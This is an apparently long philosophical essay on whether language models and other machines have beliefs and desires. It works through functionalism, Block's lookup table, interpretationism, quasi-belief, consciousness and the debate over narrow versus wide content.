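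Block was right about definitions, but the size of the table matters a great deal to what we can infer from behaviour. A network with a trillion weights is far too small to store the table. If it keeps responding sensibly in conversations that nobody has had before, it must be using the same resources over and over to work out different answers, not looking them up. Language models are therefore not lookup-table machines like Block's, although they may still have memorised answers to common questions, and the difference does not prove that they have beliefs.

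Block's example refutes the behaviourist. Whether it also refutes the functionalist depends on how we write the specification. Doyle's clauses describe inner states that act together, and the table in Block's example has no such states. Suppose the tester mentions that her cat Felix has died. A person who believes her will respond differently when the conversation turns to cat food, to holidays and to a noise in the kitchen, and one belief causes all these differences. The programmers chose each of the table's answers separately, so changing one would leave the others as they were.

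A specification for a whole system of beliefs and desires, which Lewis preferred, is easier for the table to satisfy. The machine's current position in its stored conversations determines how it would respond to anything the tester typed next. If we treat that position as one big state and assign it a full set of credences and utilities, the machine will behave just like an agent that updates on evidence and acts on the result. To exclude the machine, the functionalist has to add that the big state must have parts, each of which affects many different answers. This condition is modest, since a network that spread a belief over thousands of units could meet it, as long as the same pattern of units was at work wherever the belief made a difference.

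### Rocks, walls and thermostats

Doyle's soda machine alternates between S0 and S5 if someone feeds it a nickel every minute. A rock on a hillside warms up and its atoms move, and it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call its states in the first six minutes r₁ to r₆. If "S0" means "r₁ or r₃ or r₅" and "S5" means "r₂ or r₄ or r₆", the rock also alternates between S0 and S5.

Putnam used this trick in 1988 to argue that every ordinary object realises every specification of a certain simple type. Searle made a similar claim in 1990 about the wall behind him, which he thought was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Applied to belief, the argument is this:

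1. If we are free to choose what counts as a state, almost any object passes through the sequence of states that a specification describes.
2. An object that passes through this sequence realises the specification.
3. So almost any object realises the specification of belief and desire.
4. Rocks and walls have no beliefs, so realising the specification is not enough for having them.

Step 2 is false. The soda machine's four rows cover what it would do with either coin in either state. If someone had put in a dime in the second minute, the machine would have dispensed a soda and a nickel. The rock would not have done this. Its labels fit what happened to it over six minutes, but we can't infer from them what would have happened otherwise.

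Putnam accepted that inputs and outputs limit the choice of labels, since a rock, for example, does not take coins. He then drew the weaker but more troubling conclusion that any object with the right inputs and outputs realises every specification that fits them, whatever goes on inside it. If so, functionalism is no improvement on behaviourism. Chalmers answered him in 1996. He agreed that a specification is too easy to satisfy if its states have no parts, since an object with the right outputs then needs little more than a record of its inputs. He therefore proposed describing each state as a combination of many components. Each component must have a separate physical part, and the parts must affect one another as specified in every combination that could have arisen. This is close to the condition that excludes Block's table, because a position in the table is just a record of the conversation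 so far.

A neural network contains so many numbers that some contrived combination of them will match almost any pattern across a few texts. Researchers who find such a combination have grounds for calling it a belief only if it also matches the pattern in new texts and if changing those numbers changes what the network does.

A thermostat is a harder case than a rock, because it needs no contrived labels. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested in 1979 that a thermostat can believe that a room is too hot, too cold or all right. It detects the temperature, and it would have acted differently if the room had been warmer. If we replace the round things in our sample clauses with temperatures, a thermostat arguably satisfies the whole list. It believes the room is cold, wants it to be warm and turns on the heating. The inference clause doesn't rule it out, because that clause applies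 only to agents that believe one thing follows from another, and a thermostat never does.

McCarthy held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine (quoted in Lederman and Mahowald's 2024 paper *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). For Daniel Dennett, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing*, a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A simple thermostat fails this condition, because anyone who knows that a strip of metal bends in the cold and closes a switch can predict what the thermostat will do without attributing beliefs to it.

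The functionalist can also strengthen the specification by requiring a believer to have many beliefs and desires that combine freely. Someone who believes that a room is cold can use that belief to decide whether to store wine there, whereas a thermostat can only turn on the heating. It isn't clear how many such combinations are enough. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) proposes that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions. On this view, a language model could have something like beliefs without being on a par with a person or a much simpler machine.

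### How much has to be going on inside

The lookup table and the rock both suggest that a believer needs some inner structure. Philosophers disagree about how much. The main views are these, starting with the most demanding:

| View | What a system needs in order to have a belief | What this means for an opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Psychofunctionalism | States organised like human beliefs, as psychology describes them | We would have to compare its inner organisation with ours in detail |
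| Representationalism | An inner state that carries the content and causes behaviour | Behaviour is evidence, but only finding the state would settle the matter |
| Dispositionalism | A stable pattern of tendencies to act, to infer and, on some versions, to feel | Opacity matters little, unless the pattern includes feelings |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain well | Opacity matters little |

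Lewis took his clauses from common knowledge about the mind, whereas a psychofunctionalist takes them from the science of human cognition. If psychologists found that people's beliefs always pass through a certain kind of short-term memory, then a machine without such a memory would have no beliefs, however sensibly it acted. Block called this view chauvinistic in 1978. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, illustrates the complaint with two imaginary friends, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous. They say so, refuse to wear them and think less of people who do, but only Trina has a normal human brain. We could say that Trina "believes" they are hideous and that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, but we would then need a third word for what the two have in common, and we would use that word nearly all the time.

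Representationalists require inner states with content, though not a human kind of organisation. Jerry Fodor's version has three conditions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply to AI: the states can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or unsatisfied), they have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some neural networks contain no such states.

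Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's examples are the characters of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character is a program that calls on a language model and keeps a file of English sentences about its observations and goals. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents, asked them what they would like to do at the party and included their suggestions in its plans. The sentences in its file have content and affect what it does, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, with English as their language of thought.

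This is a strong case, but the file doesn't produce the behavior by itself. A sentence about a party leads to invitations only because the language model infers from it that a party needs guests. Doyle's means clause is therefore true of the whole program because of the one component nobody can read. Similarly, the entries in a person's diary affect what she does only because she understands them and decides to follow them. Smallville shows that an opaque network can be part of a system with readable beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the network has beliefs of its own.

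Finding inner representations in a machine would not be quite enough to show that it has beliefs either. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that language models represent the world, and asks whether any of these representations are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but a supposition or a daydream need not be. A network might represent Paris as the capital of France even if nothing about the network makes truth the standard for that representation. A functionalist would look for that standard in the representation's role, for example in whether the network corrects it when given contrary evidence.

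Dispositionalists think it is a mistake to look for inner items at all. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and feel in certain ways. Something in the brain explains these dispositions, but someone with the same dispositions and a different brain would be just as much an extravert. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to draw inferences and form intentions among those that make up a belief, and he suggests using Lewis's method to eliminate the mental words from their description. The result resembles a functional specification that ignores the details of the machinery. Other dispositionalists leave out feelings. According to Robert Stalnaker, someone who desires a thing is disposed to do what would probably achieve it if her beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that even a simple program that learns by trial and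 error might qualify on this account.

On a dispositional view, it matters which system we are talking about. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, observes that a bare language model is a model of how words are distributed in human language and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks the idea of belief is tied to behaviour, so the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as the systems around the model become more sophisticated.

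### Interpretation and quasi-belief

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain well. In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we assume that a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predict that it will act accordingly. Lederman and Mahowald say such an explanation is good when it is accurate, it yields predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and the predictions are easy to derive. It is easy to say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but this gives us no independent way to tell when the apple will want to fall.

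Attributing beliefs is much more useful for explaining language models than for explaining apples. Suppose a prompt states that Lu is a professor of French history. The model may then output that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. We could in principle explain this by the weights and the training data, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes the prompt and has some general beliefs about professors. If it then outputs, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, supposing that it believes this is still useful, because we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald say that if the model's answers were wildly inconsistent about everything, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

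They use the same test to exclude ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which mostly turned people's remarks back into questions. Someone who thinks of ELIZA as a lookup table will predict blunders that someone who thinks of it as a person won't. But the test does not exclude Block's machine, which makes no blunders. Treating it as a thinker would give accurate predictions about any conversation and would be vastly easier than searching 10⁹⁰ entries. An interpretationist must therefore either accept that Block's machine would have beliefs or add a condition about how a believer produces its behaviour. William Child calls a theory with such background conditions "supplemented" interpretationism. Under such a theory, whether a system has beliefs depends partly on what is inside it.

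Another difficulty, which matters more for opaque systems, arises if beliefs depend on the best explanation we happen to have. To someone who has never seen inside a thermostat, "it wants the room to be warm" may well be the best explanation available. A machine could then have beliefs because nobody understood how it worked, and lose them when an engineer explained it. Goldstein and Lederman avoid this with what they call objective interpretationism. In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates. Plates exist if and only if the best geological theory includes them, and beliefs exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. Nobody thinks that plates are merely "as if" objects, and Goldstein sees no reason to say so of beliefs, even if the theory posits no structured representations inside the system.

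On this version, a network's opacity leaves us unsure whether a better theory of its behaviour would do without beliefs, but it doesn't help to make the network a believer. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that a better theory would do without them, because explanations from interpretability research are about as unwieldy as those of neuroscience, which has not displaced talk of what people believe. They accept that models sometimes pass a test by picking up on a statistical quirk in the questions, and in those cases explaining the result by beliefs is worse.

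In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems we talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if treating it as a believer makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict more of it in a wide range of cases. Interpretationists hold that meeting this test is all it takes to have a belief. Chalmers uses the test only to define a new word, and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Two engineers who disagree about machine minds can then agree that a coding assistant quasi-believes a file is in a certain folder, and expect it to look there. They can establish this without examining the network's internals, which is a considerable advantage when the system is opaque.

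Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not seem to be one of degree. But ELIZA probably fails Chalmers's test. If it quasi-desired to know more about people, we should expect it to use what they told it, for example by not asking about a mother who had just died. ELIZA did almost nothing with what people said except rearrange their words. Congdon also thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. That is true, but much research can be done first.

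In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita rejects both views. He thinks that interpretationism goes too far, since it implies that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat, and that explanations using quasi-beliefs are psychological in name only and may miss whatever states the system really has. He prefers to describe AI systems with diagrams of how information flows from a query to an output. His counterpart of belief attaches a certainty between 0 and 1 to the output, and his counterpart of desire ranks possible outputs by how well they serve a goal. These are close to functional roles for credence and utility. DeVita avoids the words "belief" and "desire", but, like a functionalist, he still has to show that something in the network acts as a certainty or a goal.

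### Starting from what ChatGPT does

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can answer the question without choosing among these theories. They start from the observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They add that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires.

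Cappelen and Dever treat what ChatGPT does as evidence of a mind, not as what constitutes one, so they insist that their argument isn't functionalist, despite the resemblance. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent does not weaken the case. Similarly, they argue that Block's table and Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook, show at most that the evidence could mislead us. A sceptic would have to identify what the man or the table lacks, and then show that language models lack it too.

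Cappelen and Dever also deny that opacity is a special problem, since people are opaque too. They think interpretability research could not settle whether a machine has beliefs. They imagine someone who produces sentences using rough shortcuts. A part of her brain that knows the grammar has trained and corrected these shortcuts. She follows the rules of grammar, but a researcher who watched her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. Finding something that looks like a representation also doesn't prove that it is one. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle, you would not be thinking about Argentina.

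The Argentina example counts against researchers who judge by appearances, but much less against an experiment in which researchers alter part of a network and the network can no longer tell dogs from cats. Such an experiment shows what the part does, regardless of how it looks, and functionalists think content depends largely on what states do.

The weakest step is the initial observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds, and would put their reliability at well over 99%. Even ELIZA didn't fool people for long. A vice-president who typed to it without knowing it was a program called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences. But people earned this record in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Pre-training rewards a network for predicting what people write, so we should expect it to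 show some of the usual signs of a mind whether or not it has one, which makes those signs much weaker evidence.

This means that we need evidence beyond fluent conversation, but it doesn't show that language models lack beliefs. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) take a more cautious position that seems about right. They argue that everyday practice gives us a reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, but that further evidence could defeat this reason. They limit their claim to states that we can understand in undemanding terms, and advise more caution about consciousness.

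One can also follow Cappelen and Dever's links in the opposite direction. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. They conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald give an example that is awkward for this position. When asked for a story with a new name for a historical figure, a model called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". The name seems to refer to him, but it cannot have inherited that reference from the training data, where nobody had used it that way. If the model intended to refer to Robespierre, that would explain the reference. Lederman and Mahowald count the example as some evidence that models have intentions, but admit that a better theory of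 how readers give words their meaning might also explain it.

### Whether a believer has to be conscious

Searle thought that nothing without consciousness could have real beliefs. He compared three statements: that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". Only the first describes a mental state. The lawn is only in a condition that would make a person thirsty, and the French sentence gets its meaning from the people who use it. On Searle's view, unless a computer were conscious, its "beliefs" could only be like the lawn's thirst or the sentence's meaning.

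People keep their beliefs while they sleep, so believing something cannot require being conscious of it all the time. Schwitzgebel's version requires only dispositions to have certain experiences. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed, among other things, to feel revolted by them. He asks us to imagine someone who acts as if she finds them hideous but secretly feels delight when she sees them, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. Schwitzgebel concludes that something with no experiences at all could at best be a borderline case of a believer.

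The trumpet example shows that the wrong feelings can count against a belief, but not that a lack of feelings does. Schwitzgebel accepts that people's intuitions probably differ about a being that behaves normally and feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if advanced aliens made contact with us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. This suggests that our ordinary concept of belief does not include consciousness, but it is not conclusive, because we might be assuming that creatures so much like us in other ways were probably conscious too.

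If belief requires consciousness, we could translate a network completely into reasons and still not know whether it had beliefs. Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time. In the meantime, he proposes the term "belief*" for a state that meets every requirement for belief except consciousness. A language model has a belief* if it usually gives the relevant answer when asked, relies on it when answering related questions, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps to it until given contrary evidence.

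When Schwitzgebel tried this out in March 2025, the models of the day had stable beliefs* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not about much else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told him that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, then listed the elements in an order that put cobalt there. Those models are now long out of date, and the results concerned particular beliefs*, not machines in general. Schwitzgebel thinks that robots will make it unavoidable to talk about machines as having beliefs. If someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot goes to the drawer where it left them, the natural explanation is that it believes they are still there. He expects that people will forget the asterisk and simply say "belief".

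## The narrowness requirement and what it costs

A specification of the nursing robot's beliefs and desires has to allow for the robot going to the wrong drawer when someone has moved the pills. Doyle shows that his means clause would get such cases wrong if it referred to a fact instead of a belief. Under the altered clause, an agent that desires p comes to desire to do M if M would in fact achieve p. Opening the new drawer would get the robot its pills, so the altered clause implies that the robot wants to open it. Doyle complains that clauses of this kind treat the agent as partly omniscient.

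Doyle excludes them with a general rule that a psychological specification may refer to structures inside the agent, but not to how these match the world outside. It therefore may not mention whether a belief is true or a desire physically possible. Philosophers call a specification that obeys this rule narrow, and one that also refers to the agent's surroundings or history wide. Doyle does not object to wide theories as such, but assigns them to a separate "ecological" study of how well agents fit their environments.

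His first description of the soda machine breaks the rule because it mentions sodas, and the machine would change state in the same way even if its rack were empty. In a narrow description, a machine in S5 that receives a nickel sends a signal to the dispenser and goes into S0. Strictly, the description can't mention nickels either, since a metal disc of the right size and weight would have the same effect. That leaves only two states, two incoming signals and two outgoing ones, so the same description would fit a machine that sold bus tickets.

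### Reasons for leaving out the world

Doyle took the phrase "psychology in the narrow sense" from Putnam. Fodor called the restriction methodological solipsism in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). Solipsism is the view that nothing exists except one's own mind. The methodological version is only a rule for researchers to study a mind as if nothing else existed.

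Fodor's reason was that he thought of the mind as a kind of computer. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes Fodor's central condition, that mental processes have access only to "formal (nonsemantic) properties" of mental representations. A pocket calculator adds by changing patterns of voltage, and the result is the same whether the numbers stand for apples or pounds. If thinking works the same way, only the form of a representation, not what it stands for, can affect what happens next.

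In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991, Stich (2011) restates his 1978 principle that any state a psychological explanation properly mentions must depend only on the organism's current internal physical state. An exact physical duplicate of you would therefore share all your explanatory psychological states, wherever it lived. Stich's argument does not depend on comparing minds with computers.

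Stich thought this too obvious to need much support, but others have argued for it. One argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets out, is that causes act locally, so surroundings can affect what people do only by changing something inside them. Another is that we should compare the powers of two things under the same conditions. An astronaut who lifts a weight on the Moon that you cannot lift on Earth is not thereby stronger than you. Similarly, if you get water by turning on a tap and your duplicate on a dry planet does not, the difference is in your surroundings rather than your powers.

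Doyle points out that descriptions of machines were narrow well before philosophers called for narrow psychology. A finite state machine, the simplest kind of computing machine, is completely described by two functions. If the machine is in state S and receives input I, then F(S, I) is its output and G(S, I) is its next state. Neither function depends on facts that have not reached the machine as inputs. To make a soda machine return the coin whenever its rack was empty, an engineer would have to add a sensor to detect the empty rack. Likewise, a language model's next-token probabilities depend on its weights and the text in its context window. If that text contains a false statement, its falsity doesn't affect the probabilities unless something in the weights or elsewhere in the text conflicts with the statement.

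Programmers often describe machines in wide terms. A bank, for example, wants its accounting software to track customers and balances, not patterns of bits. But some AI programs of Doyle's day had to revise their own beliefs and goals by applying rules to themselves. When a reason maintenance system did this, it had only its own current state to work with, so its rules could refer only to items in that state. Doyle concluded that philosophers and AI researchers had arrived at narrow theories separately, philosophers to predict behaviour and AI researchers to build programs that could adapt.

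### Same head, different thought

Doyle's original means clause avoids omniscience by mentioning what the agent believes instead of what is the case. But the clause is still not narrow if what a belief is about depends on something outside the agent. In an example Doyle borrows from David Kaplan, someone thinks on Monday, "Today is beautiful." On Tuesday she can think the same thing about Monday by thinking, "Yesterday was beautiful." If she loses track of the days and thinks this on Wednesday, believing she is remembering Monday, her thought is about Tuesday, even though there may be no difference inside her.

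Putnam's example of Twin Earth, from 1975, is much better known. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, and both of them say, "Water is wet." Putnam argues that Oscar is talking about H₂O, although he has never heard of it, and that his twin, who has never come across any H₂O, is talking about XYZ. It seems to follow that Oscar believes that water is wet and his twin does not. (The human body is mostly water, so the twins could not really be exact duplicates. Putnam's other examples, such as one that swaps aluminium and molybdenum, do not have this flaw.)

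Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that other people's use of words can make the same sort of difference. In his example, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge imagines that the same man, with the same body and inner history, had grown up in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatic complaints in general. His belief would then have been about this wider class of ailments, and it could have been true. In both communities the man defers to experts on exactly what the word covers. Burge gives similar examples about sofas and contracts, so the problem extends beyond chemistry and medicine.

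Some philosophers reject these verdicts. Gabriel Segal points out that people used to reason about phlogiston, and some still reason about ghosts. There is nothing in anyone's surroundings for these thoughts to be about, yet they help explain what people do. Segal thinks the man with the sore thigh has a concept of his own, which he wrongly associates with the word "arthritis". This view is awkward, because many patients are slightly wrong about what arthritis is, and it would be odd if none of them had any beliefs about it.

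*Précis of narrow content* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, 2020) gives a simpler example. When Juhani is hungry, he believes that Juhani is hungry, but a duplicate of him in a far-off land does not believe this. Ordinary descriptions of what people believe are therefore often wide. Stich combined this point with his principle about duplicates and concluded that a scientific psychology should not use the everyday notions of belief and desire.

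### A specification with the contents removed

Doyle works out what a wholly narrow version of his means clause would look like. In "A desires p", p stands for a proposition, and which proposition A desires may depend on A's surroundings, so the narrow version cannot mention p. Replacing "A desires p" with "A thinks that it desires p" does not help, because what that thought is about may also depend on A's surroundings. Whatever carries the thought, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or a data structure in a computer, is certainly inside A. Doyle treats these carriers as sentences in an inner language.

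If all agents had the same inner language, we could still write one clause for everyone. Doyle finds this implausible. Different species and machines would hardly share every feature of a language, and even among human beings, genes and education vary. The inner language probably also changes as the agent learns. The clause therefore has to mention a particular agent at a particular time:

- Before: if A desires p, and believes that doing M would achieve p, then A comes to desire to do M.
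- After: if A holds sentences S₁ and S₂ of A's present inner language, then A adopts sentence S₃ of that language.

We would also have to write out S₁, S₂ and S₃ in full, because we could no longer pick them out by what they mean. We would need a separate list of clauses for every agent at every moment, although functionalism was attractive because very different things could satisfy the same specification. Oddly, a sentence stored in memory during childhood might also mean nothing in the adult's language.

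The new clause is also no longer rationalising, because it does not show whether adopting S₃ is sensible or absurd. A full record of a language model's arithmetic is already a narrow description of this sort, since it is accurate but gives no reasons.

I think Doyle's rule combines two demands, and the robot's case supports only one of them. It shows that a clause must not assume that an agent's beliefs are true. A clause can meet this demand and still mention the robot's belief about the pills, even if that belief is about those particular pills only because of where the robot works. The stricter demand, which leads to S₁ and S₂, is that nothing in the clause may depend on anything outside the agent. That demand needs the arguments from computation and duplicates to support it.

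### Movements and actions

The same difficulty arises with the actions in the specification. Doyle's choice clause ends with the agent doing M, which might be taking an umbrella or opening a drawer. If the drawer is locked, the robot does not open it, whatever it believes and wants. A strictly narrow clause could mention only the agent's own contribution, such as a muscle contraction, a signal to a motor or, for a language model, a sequence of tokens.

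But desires do not rationalise contractions and signals as such. A woman's desire to stay dry makes it reasonable for her to take her umbrella. It makes a certain movement of her right arm reasonable only because the umbrella is on her right. If it were on her left, the same desire would make a different movement reasonable. Conversely, the same arm movement can be a greeting in the street and a bid at an auction. A list of movements therefore leaves out what actions done for the same reason have in common.

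This problem is easy to see when a language model uses tools. The same string of characters may delete a file on one computer and do nothing on another. A wish to free up disk space would explain why the model deleted the file, but it explains why the model produced the string only if the string is a way of deleting the file.

We could say instead that the agent tries to do M, since a robot can try to open a locked drawer. This allows for failure, but trying has a content just as wanting does, and trying to open that particular drawer is no narrower than wanting to. Inputs raise a similar problem, because "facing something round" describes more than the signals that reach the agent. Fodor declined to explain what "inputs" and "outputs" are, in a remark that Devitt uses as an epigraph.

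### Doyle's definition of a mind

Doyle accepted these drawbacks and made narrowness part of his definition of a mind. He defined the possible minds as the narrowly realised theories, each consisting of a theory and something whose internal states make it true. The theory may be about beliefs and desires, stimuli and responses, or Freud's ego, superego and id. It may be simple or complex, and it need not be one that a computer could carry out.

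The definition counts many things as possible minds, including a soda machine and the whole universe, with the laws of physics as its psychology. Doyle's other examples include the United States economy with a correct economic theory, *Hamlet* with an accurate analysis of the play, and the natural numbers with the axioms of arithmetic. The definition is this broad because we can count everything a theory refers to as part of the agent, which leaves nothing in the theory that refers to anything outside it.

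Doyle has mixed feelings about this and calls the apparent "intellectual imperialism" distasteful. He replies that such a broad definition does no harm, because the science is meant to distinguish among the minds it admits, and it must cover trivial and bizarre minds to explain what makes them so. That is reasonable for a classification of all possible minds, but it means that we cannot use narrowness to determine which things have beliefs. Narrowness does not even restrict a theory until someone decides where the agent ends. We need the rationalising clauses to separate a person from an economy, but strict narrowness leaves those clauses without content.

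Doyle did suggest how a theory might recover some generality, though he had no such theory to offer. It could describe what the members of a species have in common and add that each member, at each time, has some personal language that fits the general pattern.

### Stich's syntactic psychology

Stich described a theory of this shape in 1983. The researcher first specifies a set of abstract formulas and the formal relations between them. She then proposes that each organism's inner states can be paired with the formulas so that the causal relations among the states mirror the formal relations among the formulas. One clause might be that anyone in the states paired with "F" and "if F then G" tends to go into the state paired with "G". The pairing can differ from one organism to the next, so a single theory can cover physically quite different brains. This answers much of Doyle's complaint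 about generality.

Stich agrees with Devitt that a state has its syntactic form only because of how it interacts with other states, so we could not identify that form by looking at one piece of the brain. The proposal could therefore apply to a neural network in which nothing looks like a sentence. Stich distinguishes "skinny" syntax, which depends only on how inner states affect one another, from "fat" syntax, which he prefers and which also depends on what stimuli produce those states and what behaviour they cause.

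However, two people can believe the same thing while their states differ in fat syntax. Suppose a friend had told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room. She and a sighted, hearing person given the same report would both have believed it. But many sights and sounds could have produced this belief in the other person and not in Keller, so the two states differ in their fat syntax.

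Mismatches also occur in the opposite direction. In a 1983 chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich describes Mrs T, a former employee of his family who gradually lost her memory in old age. Shortly before her death she could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she no longer knew what assassination or dying was. Suppose that the illness had erased her other memories but left this one intact, so that it would still interact with the others in the usual way if someone restored them. A theory that sorts beliefs by their potential causes and effects implies that she still believed McKinley was assassinated. Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she did not.

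Stich concludes that if the mind is a computer, most everyday generalisations about belief and desire will probably not be true of the states that a good theory of the mind describes. This follows only if a belief must have exactly the same role in everyone who has it. Lewis required only that states come near enough to filling the roles. Keller's state would have led her to most of the conclusions about the cat that other people would reach, and that may well be near enough. Mrs T is not a serious problem for Lewis either, because he assigned beliefs to a whole system at once, and hardly anything else about her supported the claim that she believed anything about an assassination.

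### Contents that duplicates share

Another response to Twin Earth is to keep contents in the specification but use only those that duplicates share. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, shows why this would be useful. When Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", both thoughts are about him. But only the first is sure to make him jump, since he might have forgotten that he is Ned Block. If you also think "I am in danger of being run over", you will jump too, although your thought is about you. To predict who will jump, we need to know how people think of the person in danger, and it matters less who that person is.

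Philosophers have proposed several kinds of narrow content. One candidate is a description. Oscar and his twin might both think of water as the clear, colourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. But "liquid" and "lake" may themselves have wide contents. We could replace them with further descriptions, but it is not clear that we would ever reach words whose contents were entirely narrow.

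Another candidate is a thought's role in reasoning. This works well for "and". If a person who believes both P and Q tends to believe P\*Q, and a person who believes P\*Q tends to believe both P and Q, it is natural to conclude that \* means "and". It is much less obvious that a pattern of inferences could give the content of "water". If every inference helps determine content, almost any new belief changes the contents of all the old ones. A role in reasoning also doesn't by itself settle what would make a thought true.

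In 1987 Fodor proposed that a narrow content is a function from surroundings to ordinary contents. The function that Oscar shares with his twin yields the content that H₂O is wet if the thinker learned about "water" on Earth, and the content that XYZ is wet if the thinker learned about it on Twin Earth. The relevant surroundings are mainly those where the thinker acquired the thought. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth, his "water" thoughts would still be about H₂O when he landed.

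Critics complained that nobody could say what a narrow content was, since any English sentence has an ordinary, wide content. Stich, though he opposed narrow content, offered Fodor a way to specify it using square brackets. Someone believes that [water is wet] if she believes that water is wet or is a duplicate of someone who does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes the contents very coarse, because an expert chemist and someone as ignorant as Oscar both believe that [water is wet].

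A function from surroundings to contents is also neither true nor false until we specify the surroundings. An idea of Robert Stalnaker's may let us avoid this problem. Suppose that Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks, "That beaker contains water." Each row of the table describes a situation he might be in and shows when his thought would be true, given the content it would have there.

| Oscar's situation | If the beaker holds XYZ | If it holds H₂O | If it holds sulphuric acid |
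|---|---|---|---|
| The lakes and the beaker contain XYZ | **true** | false | false |
| The lakes and the beaker contain H₂O | false | **true** | false |
| The lakes contain H₂O, the beaker acid | false | true | **false** |

Oscar knows no chemistry, so he cannot tell which row describes his situation. The bold entries on the diagonal show whether his thought would be true in each situation if he were actually in it. Roughly, the thought is true if the beaker contains the same stuff as the lakes around him. This "diagonal" content has truth conditions, and Oscar shares it with his twin.

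To work out a diagonal content, we must decide what counts as having the same thought in another situation. If we require only the same inner sentence, we must include situations in which that sentence means that dogs have fur. If we require the same ordinary content, we exclude the twin. If we require the same narrow content, the definition is circular. Chalmers avoids the problem by considering every fully detailed way the world might be, whether or not anyone in it has the thought, and asking which of these ways fit the thought. "I am a philosopher" can then be true of a philosopher who isn't having that thought. Lewis defended a related view.

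Contents like these can go directly into Doyle's means clause. Oscar and his twin both want a drink of the stuff that fills the lakes around them, and both believe a trip to the well would get them one, so the same clause covers them. It also covers agents with quite different inner languages, which was the generality Doyle thought he had lost. A functionalist still has to explain why a state has one narrow content rather than another, but can answer, as before, that the correct assignment is the one that best fits all the clauses together. By 1994, Fodor himself no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

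### Mirror Man

The most thorough attack on narrow content is a 2018 book by Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne. According to Bourget and Mendelovici's summary in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (2021), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that every version of the view that some content depends only on a subject's internal state is either false or "pointless". They agree that we can assign narrow contents to thoughts, for example by giving every thought the same content, but they doubt that any such assignment explains anything worth explaining.

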